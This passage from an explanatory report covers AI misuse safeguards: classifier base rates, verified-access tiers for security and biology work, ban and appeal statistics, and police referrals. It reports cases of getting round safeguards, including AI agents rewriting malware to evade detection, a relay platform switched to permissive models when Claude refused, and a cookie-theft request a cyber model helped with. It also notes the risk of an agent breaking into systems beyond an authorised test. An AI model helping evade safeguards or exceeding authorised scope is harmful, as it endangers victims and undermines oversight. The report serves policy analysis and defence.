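where q is the share of sessions that are malicious, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of honest sessions that it wrongly flags. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters.

| Invented case, per million sessions | Malicious sessions caught | Honest sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
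|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Filter catches every malicious session | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 sessions are malicious | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Catching every attacker would barely change the result. For about half of the filter's flags to be correct, it would have to raise one-hundredth as many false alarms, or attackers would have to be a hundred times more common.

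The filter can still be worth using. In the first invented case in the previous section, one request in 100,000 was malicious, as here, and the model's help added an average of $1 million of harm per malicious request. Stopping 9.5 attackers would then prevent $9.5 million of harm, or $9,500 for each of the 1,000 sessions wrongly blocked, and few blocked answers are worth that much. Without a filter, the developer would have to refuse the whole class of requests, which was worthwhile only if a legitimate request was worth less than $10. The calculation favors the filter by assuming that a blocked attacker gives up, but the gap between $10 and $9,500 leaves a lot of room for error.

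An automatic ban is much harder to justify than blocking a single request. A user who is wrongly blocked can rephrase the question or look up the answer, but a business may lose a product that runs on the model if it is banned by mistake. A ban also prevents only the harm that an attacker would have done after the block, and it may prevent little of that if they can open another account.

False alarms would affect heavy users most. If they occurred at random, an honest person with 1,000 sessions a year would have a 63% chance of at least one. A developer that banned people after a single flag would lose most of these customers within about a year.

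Waiting for several flags on one account before acting could still catch honest users, because false alarms aren't random. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose all 1,000 false alarms fall on chemists and biologists, who account for 1% of sessions. The filter then flags one in ten of their sessions, and about a third of these users would collect at least three flags in 20 sessions, compared with about one honest user in a million if false alarms were random.

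A second automatic check has the same problem, because whatever made the chemist look suspicious to the first filter may also make them look suspicious to the second. If the second check wrongly confirms a tenth of the false alarms, 100 of the 1,000 honest users remain flagged, along with nine attackers. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, only one honest user would remain flagged along with the nine attackers, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right.

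Human reviewers can use information that a filter lacks, such as what a customer's company sells. At five minutes a flag, the 1,010 flags in the example would take a reviewer about 84 hours. Reviewing every flag is feasible for a million sessions but not for billions, so a large developer has to use software to select which flags a person sees. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a developer's accuracy from the number of accounts it bans unless it also reports how many of those bans it later reversed. Even then, some innocent people won't have appealed.

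### How filters compare with other safeguards

Filters are one of several ways to stop misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 GovAI review by Isabella Duan and colleagues, divides current practice into three levels. At the model level, developers filter training data and then train the model further, for example to refuse harmful requests. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control who has access. At the governance level, they test a model before deciding on what conditions to release it.

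The four technical safeguards differ most in whether they can take account of who is asking. Data filtering can't, because a model that never learned how a pathogen spreads is as unhelpful to somebody designing a vaccine as it is to a terrorist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* raises this as a reason filtering may not work well for dangerous knowledge, since much of it is dual use.

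Some developers instead try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which is called unlearning. This can be much cheaper than retraining the model on filtered data. However, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites research suggesting that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without removing it. Even a method that did remove it would deny the knowledge to vaccine designers as well as terrorists.

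Data filtering still works after people download the model, when monitoring and access control no longer do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that filtering the training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weights models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can get around this protection by supplying the missing dual-use knowledge themselves. An attacker who already has the right papers could give them to the model. But finding those papers and knowing which ones matter is a good part of what a novice would want the model for.

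Refusal training is better at distinguishing between requests, but it relies only on the conversation, where people can lie. It is still worth having because it requires little extra computation at the time of use and may be the only safeguard left when a small company runs an open model without filters.

Monitoring and access control can use information from outside the conversation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes monitoring as a way to detect somebody who is trying to reach a dangerous ability and respond before they can do severe harm. Access restrictions reserve the ability for vetted groups and uses, so that fewer people can try. The base-rate problem affects monitoring far more than access restrictions. If only a vetted group can use a dangerous ability, there are fewer sessions to watch and fewer false alarms, but honest people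 without credentials can't use it either.

DeepMind also points out that a developer may need none of this if it can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This argument was common for early models, but it has become harder to make for frontier models now that they beat most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions.

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that all current safeguards are flawed but that layering them can protect much better. In a small example from Anthropic's tests, the probe and the separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than either one alone. Adding another layer of the same kind would probably have helped less. This is a reason to combine different kinds of safeguards, such as access control and filters, since stealing a password is quite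 different from finding a clever prompt.

### The pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

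Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported the pause. It applies to models that Anthropic has already trained and has no set end date, because it lasts until the classifiers are good enough. The pause is separate from another decision in the same essay, to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

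Anthropic stopped releasing models less than a year after reporting its best filter results. One explanation is that the same filter lets through more harm when the model behind it is more capable. In a hypothetical case where malicious requests do an average of $10 of harm each, a filter that catches 95% of them reduces the average to 50 cents. If a new model gives attackers five times as much uplift, the average with the same filter rises to $2.50. To get back to 50 cents, Anthropic would have to catch 99%, which would probably mean flagging more honest users.

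Another possible explanation is that the January results covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic may not have found a setting for its hacking filters that stops enough attacks without making the model useless to programmers. Amodei doesn't say in the quoted passage which classifiers fell short.

The pause cost Anthropic sales, which is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously. It also shows that a developer can make filters a condition of release, not just fix them afterwards. But the term "general release" still allows Anthropic to offer the models to selected customers, as it did with Mythos 5.

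The pause also can't stop an attacker from going to another company. Timm and colleagues' results suggest that in July, anyone whom Claude refused could have got help from Grok for the price of a restaurant meal. For abilities that only Anthropic's new models have, the pause delays attackers until a rival with weaker filters catches up. Anthropic could make its decision easier to judge by publishing its standard for resuming general releases, including how many attacks the classifiers must stop and how many honest requests they may refuse. Otherwise, when releases resume, outsiders won't know whether the filters improved or the company accepted a lower standard.

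## Access for verified security and biology professionals

Refusing all hacking requests also shuts out defenders, because attackers and defenders might make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Verified access bases the decision on who is asking as well as on the request.

The developer checks who the applicant is, usually from a government identity document or a company's registration. It asks what work they do and whether they have permission to test the systems involved. To hold approved users accountable, it has them accept terms, links their requests to a named account and monitors their activity. Verifying someone's identity does not show what they plan to do, and anyone can invent a legitimate project, but people who have given their real names have more to lose by lying.

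Suppose a million people apply, 100 of them malicious, and the checks admit 90% of the honest applicants but only 5% of the malicious ones. Five attackers then get in, or about one member in 180,000, compared with one applicant in 10,000. If thieves take over one account in 100,000, they add another nine attackers. In this hypothetical case, the developer would gain more from better account security than from stricter identity checks. Stricter checks would probably also turn away more honest applicants, in addition to the roughly 100,000 already refused.

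### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it considered its most capable cybersecurity model yet. It expected other developers, including those that publish open weights, to offer similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to have them first. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work and invited security teams to express interest in more permissive models. Participants still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

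By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with looser ones, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration tests and exploit development. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June.

Many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That month OpenAI introduced its two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which address different causes of refusal. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model's trained refusals. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often.

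OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each model completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and Blue access raised this only to 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue access therefore gives almost no help with this kind of work, though it may help a good deal with ordinary defence, which the test didn't cover.

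One sample request asked for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Cookies often keep people logged in to their accounts, so the program would be as useful to a thief as to a tester showing a client the danger. In February, OpenAI had given credential theft as an example of a clearly malicious request. Much of the protection against misuse by Red members now depends on OpenAI having admitted the right people.

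The tiers as OpenAI now describes them are:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models for secure coding, code review and patching | All specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on older general models, up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in tasks such as malware analysis and incident response | Standard safeguards on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; no specialised cyber models |
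| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newer models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, for penetration tests and exploit development | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a separate approval |

Neither tier permits members to test systems without authorisation or to pass their access to anyone else. Both are off by default. A Blue member who moves from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra, but for now individual researchers get no special help from its newest models.

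Individuals must pass government ID and know-your-customer checks, which the identity company Persona carries out for OpenAI, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. It announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026, but later gave existing members until 1 October, according to its help pages.

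A hardware-backed passkey is a login credential stored on a small physical device. Its secret part never leaves the device, so a fake login page can't collect it as it could a password. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose, because it wants one that nobody can copy or sync to another machine. The rule also creates a risk for honest members, who may permanently lose their accounts if they lose every sign-in method and recovery key. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection for them.

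### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and the Mythos models

Anthropic's programme also began with a single level of access. Anthropic separated uses that applicants couldn't unlock through the programme from "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which verified defenders could. In October 2026, it replaced this with three tiers. Anthropic gives these details:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
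|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

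For Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan, a photo ID and a description of their security work. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must document its employer's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and show evidence of its skill, such as a recognised certification. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic access programme, move into this tier without new approval for current models.

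Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks. The ban on denial-of-service attacks makes the programme stricter than Anthropic's Usage Policy, whose exception for authorised research seems to allow them when the system's owner agrees. For example, a bank can hire a firm to test whether its website can withstand a flood of traffic, but the firm can't use the programme for that test. The new ban on cryptanalysis also applies to members.

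Membership also gives access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Like the previous pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic redirects requests for penetration testing or exploits to its Opus models. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to include others.

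The October tiers made Mythos much more widely available. A volunteer who maintains a popular program can now use it with Defense Access, without an employer or a professional certificate. This partly addresses the concern that verification excludes the people whose requests would benefit the public most. However, that tier's safeguards still apply, so Anthropic may still block the volunteer from developing an exploit.

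### Biology has narrower entrances

Security membership doesn't help biologists, because it leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place. Anthropic redirects life-science research and development questions from Fable 5.1 to its Opus models. Its filters now interrupt harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than when Fable 5 launched, but that change is of little use to someone designing a drug.

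Professionals without access may miss out on considerable capabilities. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets, an early step in developing many medicines, and sent the designs to outside laboratories. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Scientists must join the Life Sciences Verification Program to use these abilities with safeguards suited to professional research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants when it announced Mythos 5.1. It planned to admit the wider research community later, but the announcement did not give the number of participants or the criteria for joining.

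Anthropic has been much quicker to offer scientists its ordinary products. In August 2026, it opened 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions to them (Anthropic, *Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). These subscriptions don't unlock Claude's restricted biology capabilities.

OpenAI also restricts access narrowly. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Members get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation.

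Granting access to institutions rather than individuals makes some sense for laboratory work, since a university can supervise its staff and control who handles a pathogen. It makes less sense for a computational biologist who works alone and sends designs to an outside laboratory. Still, it is reasonable for developers to be more cautious about biology than security, because nobody can patch a pathogen after its release.

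### The case for admitting many defenders

OpenAI argues that attackers will soon use AI at great speed and scale, so defenders have only a short time to prepare. Its own use of GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests what they could do in that time. OpenAI used the model to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined to get past one of its protective barriers. Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. OpenAI also found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system that could let an intruder gain extra privileges.

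These discoveries are good evidence that the model is useful but weaker evidence for admitting outsiders, because OpenAI made them without a membership programme. OpenAI could keep checking public software itself, but it can't do the same for a hospital's private code, and somebody at the hospital has to install the fixes. The discoveries also show how much a dishonest member could do with the same model.

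Members of these programmes give favourable accounts. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm in OpenAI's partner programme, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. An executive at ArmorCode, which Anthropic admitted to its programme, told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". Both firms benefit from being seen as trusted users. ArmorCode's argument is also incomplete, because criminals who can't get into a programme must use a weaker model or find a jailbreak. The case for giving defenders the best tools grows stronger the more easily attackers can do either.

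Organisations that can't join may still benefit through a member. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike that use the restricted models on their customers' behalf without giving them access. Anthropic likewise lets approved firms run a managed service, in which customers receive a finished report or repaired code but never prompt the model. These arrangements extend the benefits without giving thousands of organisations a powerful hacking tool. They also send business to companies that are already large and trusted.

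### Independent researchers, small firms and foreign applicants

Independent researchers have reason to complain that their access stops at the lowest special tier. OpenAI normally limits individuals to Blue, so a bug hunter who wants help writing a proof-of-concept exploit can't apply for the tier designed for it. Anthropic limits them to Defense Access, which covers validating vulnerabilities. That may be enough for much bug bounty work, but offensive testing requires the tier above. Developers can defend these limits on the grounds that an organisation has managers, contracts and a reputation to protect, though an organisation can also have a dishonest employee, and a lone researcher may have a long public record of responsible work.

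Anthropic has made some allowance for small security firms. A firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recent credit, in the firm's name, for discovering a flaw listed in the public CVE register. Without that or a recognised accreditation, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who has just started a one-person company could fail every test except the CVE credit. Once admitted, a firm still needs Anthropic's separate approval for each service it sells to clients, whereas an in-house team can start testing its employer's systems as soon as it has access.

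Location can also count against an applicant. Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing access include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert its access or force it to share that access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

Similar, reasonable concerns motivate Anthropic's regional and ownership rule. But the rules can leave an honest company vulnerable because of its location. If a US researcher finds a flaw in software used worldwide, the company can install the fix like everyone else, but it gets no such benefit for programs its own staff wrote. Access to the highest tier also depends on a review involving the US government, which may have its own reasons for preferring some countries.

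### Refusals, appeals and continued blocks

An applicant whom OpenAI refuses can try again if the verification page allows it. Otherwise, support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for impostors to learn how to pass, but it also prevents honest applicants from finding out whether they were refused because of a blurred photograph or a mistaken suspicion.

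OpenAI has acknowledged and corrected a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue members affected and apologised. Those it emailed had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. Members can also lose approval by turning off the required account security, and turning it back on doesn't automatically restore their access.

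Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to provide stronger evidence. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while waiting for a decision on the higher one. Anthropic publishes general reasons for refusal, but the help page describes no appeal to anyone outside the team that runs the programme. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is a specific ground for removal.

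Admitted members can still run into blocks. Fintable (2026) published an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team advised a member who had this problem. The team said that some work, such as developing ransomware, would stay blocked regardless of membership. For work within the approved scope, the member could use a form to submit the blocked request for human review. This single case doesn't show how common such blocks are, but both companies warn on their help pages that approved members will sometimes encounter them.

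The evidence on who gets access is poor. The companies' help pages give requirements and, in Anthropic's case, target times, but not how many people apply, where they live or how many succeed. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* introduces *CVP Landscape Report 2026* as the first public map of how the industry uses verified access, but the report comes from a vendor that is itself a member, and a map of members can't show whom Anthropic refused. Approval figures by country, organisation size and tier would show more about fairness, and the companies could publish them without disclosing how they detect impostors.

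### Privacy and misuse by members

Security researchers must provide sensitive personal information to be verified. Anthropic may ask for a live selfie as well as a passport or another photo ID. It also stores members' data by default so that it can look for misuse. Those records could include details of unpatched vulnerabilities, which would be valuable to anyone who stole them.

Large customers have more ways to avoid this. An organisation with a data retention exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme without Anthropic storing its data. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse under this system. Customer review should work well against a thief or a rogue employee,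 but much less well if the organisation itself is dishonest. An independent researcher, whose history may be just as clean, normally has to let Anthropic store the data.

Both companies have concentrated on account theft, which is easier to prevent than misuse by account holders with bad intentions. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login even for Defense Access and no longer allows API keys there, because a thief who copies a key can use it from another machine. Organisations in the higher tiers must also attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, though a careless firm could attest to this without doing it. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

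None of this stops a member who decides to misuse their own account. A real name makes it easier to hold them responsible, and monitoring may catch them, but a competent tester's attack on a client's server can look much like a criminal's. The developer usually can't check with the server's owner before each request, so it relies on the member's word that the owner agreed.

A member can also cause harm unintentionally. A tester with a clean record and a hardware key could still start an agent that leaves the test network and breaks into a system whose owner had not agreed to the test. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, meaning that a model may act against its user's intentions. It advises members to run security work in isolated environments and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them.

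## Enforcement records: bans, misuse reports and police referrals

Screening customers can't keep out everyone who means harm, so developers also close accounts, investigate groups of suspicious users and sometimes contact the police. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from totals and selected cases that developers publish.

### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals for each half-year since July 2024. The last column is calculated from the others.

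| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and it gives no reason for the increase. Claude may have had more users, and the total may also cover more rules than before. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy, but by January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and its regional rule.

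Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban. A banned account could therefore belong to a student in Shanghai who wanted help with an essay, or be one of thousands that a reseller opened under false names. Anthropic doesn't break down the total number of banned accounts by reason.

Serious misuse probably accounts for very few of the bans. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds were used to make malware or other offensive tools. Anthropic may have banned more accounts for such activity than it analysed, but even ten times that number would be less than 1% of its bans in the second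 half of 2025 alone.

Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. The 42,000 bans overturned on appeal were 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026, three times the share in the previous period. This suggests that Anthropic banned more innocent people when it banned accounts faster, although more lenient reviewers would produce the same figures.

The true error rate is probably higher than 0.37%, because many people who lose an account don't appeal. If only one wrongly banned user in ten appealed and won, there were 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of the total. Fake accounts also make the rate look lower than it is for real customers. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were fakes whose bans nobody would contest, the 42,000 reinstated accounts would be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by rechecking a random sample of bans,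 including those that nobody appealed.

Nor can a customer work out the chance of losing an account, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of active accounts alongside the bans.

Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for banned accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic do both publish the number of reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 and Anthropic sent 15,079. Most of Anthropic's came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and is much more certain than judging what someone means to do with an answer. The gap between the two totals is weak evidence about the companies' users,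 since ChatGPT probably has far more of them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers and colleagues score developers on what they disclose, is a wider but older comparison. By 2024, most of the developers it covered gave at least general details of enforcement. Google said it had taken no action under its generative AI policy, which could mean that there were no violations or that Google wasn't checking for them.

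### Three cases from the threat reports

Developers also publish case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted over the previous eight months. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. When security products began to detect its malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. By the time Anthropic stopped the operation, the group had already stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

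Outsiders could confirm part of this. In July, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic also published technical traces that other defenders can look for in their own systems. This is good evidence that the campaign existed, but the evidence of Claude's part in it comes from Anthropic's own records. Closing the group's accounts did not recover the data or remove the malware from victims' computers.

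The best-documented biology case began at an earlier stage, with a grant application. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a proposal to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further, even though the filter had stopped every exchange about the proposal.

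A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and informed other AI companies and governments. The ban worked less well in this case than the filter on biology questions, because the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it to use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

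Readers can't check the case themselves because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Withholding them was fair, since Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the biology findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. An expert can judge from a report whether the research it describes is dangerous, but would need the underlying conversations to judge whether the description is accurate.

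OpenAI's case is easier for outsiders to examine. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's ban on a group of Russian accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI started with AI-generated social media posts and traced them to a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia. The campaign was already public but seems to have reached few people. Anyone can compare the copied papers with the originals, but only OpenAI can confirm where the accounts came from and what their owners asked ChatGPT to do.

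### Judgements about intent, and misuse that nobody finds

Some people Anthropic banned may have been doing worthwhile science. In two further cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, partly in search of painkillers and other medicines. The filters let most of this work through by design, because their purpose is to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers for evading its regional restrictions.

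The regional rule thus gave Anthropic a clear reason to act when the biology was ambiguous, but a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept their account. The researcher's location shouldn't have decided whether the account was banned if the work was too dangerous to assist. If the work was safe enough to assist, the cases are better evidence of people getting around a regional ban than of biological misuse. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun objects that companies in this position make value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

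Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because their safeguards work. In the avian influenza case, filters on the stronger models meant a researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could offer mostly clerical help. But the report covers December to August, and Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of those months, so attackers had much less time to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to detect misuse.

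A ban may also just move the misuse elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work, and the 2025 report of the same title describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban. Each developer sees only the part of an operation that uses its own service. If a banned attacker switches from Claude to another company's model, Anthropic records a successful ban even if the attack goes ahead.

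The amount of misuse that developers miss is the hardest figure to obtain, but they could estimate it by comparing separate ways of finding abusers. Suppose a filter finds 100 abusive accounts in a month, outside tips identify 80, and 40 accounts appear on both lists. The filter caught half of the accounts identified by tips. If it also caught half of all abusive accounts, there were about 200 in total, of which the developer found 140 and missed 60. This estimate would be too low if skilled attackers tend to avoid both methods. A more direct test would be to let outside evaluators misuse the service from accounts unknown to the enforcement team, then count how many the team closes.

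### OpenAI's referrals to the police

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities over possible violence it had noticed on ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how a conversation comes to be reported to the police. Automated systems flag it, and trained staff then read it in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a fuller investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police, but most bans for violence do not lead to a police report.

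The user doesn't need to have named a target, a weapon and a time. This is sensible, because few people would type out a complete plan, but it makes it easier to misjudge someone who is angry or writing a crime novel. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It cites two news stories as support, one of them about a farmer in Brazil. The man allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about plans to attack the police and kill his son, who was eight. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

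The referral may have protected a child, but no court had established that when Rijo described the case. The dates mean that the man was in custody by about 20 June, so the referral wasn't one of the 200 in the third quarter. The lawyer's complaint has some merit whatever the facts, because a sentence typed during a role-play can look very different beside the reply that prompted it.

OpenAI didn't publish how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how many it made in earlier quarters. Over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health in January, so 200 referrals in three months is roughly one for every million of those users. A slightly lower referral threshold could easily double the number of referrals, even if users were no more violent than before.

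With government data requests, unlike police referrals, the authorities approach the company. OpenAI received 309 such requests in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the following six months.

OpenAI is also adding milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause is much easier to reverse than a ban or a police visit, so it is a better response to weak evidence.

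OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It hasn't committed to including the number of referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats ended automatically. The most useful addition would be the share of referrals that the police judged worth pursuing. This measure would be imperfect, since the police can make mistakes too, but it would come from outside OpenAI.

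### Resellers, routers and stolen keys

Developers ban accounts, but the person misusing an account may not be its owner. According to Anthropic, one hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A stolen key lets a criminal use the model at the owner's expense and makes the owner look responsible. If the developer closes the whole account, the victim loses access too.

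Resellers cause the opposite problem, because many people can share one account. Anthropic found an account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic can't warn or ban an individual customer, because only the reseller knows who sent which message.

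OpenAI's approval rule tries to make intermediaries responsible for handling misuse by their customers. Approved model routers and similar services must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently across their own services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A router that knows its customers can close one person's account without cutting off the others. The rule also makes it easier for OpenAI to act against unapproved services, since it no longer has to show that any of their users did something harmful.

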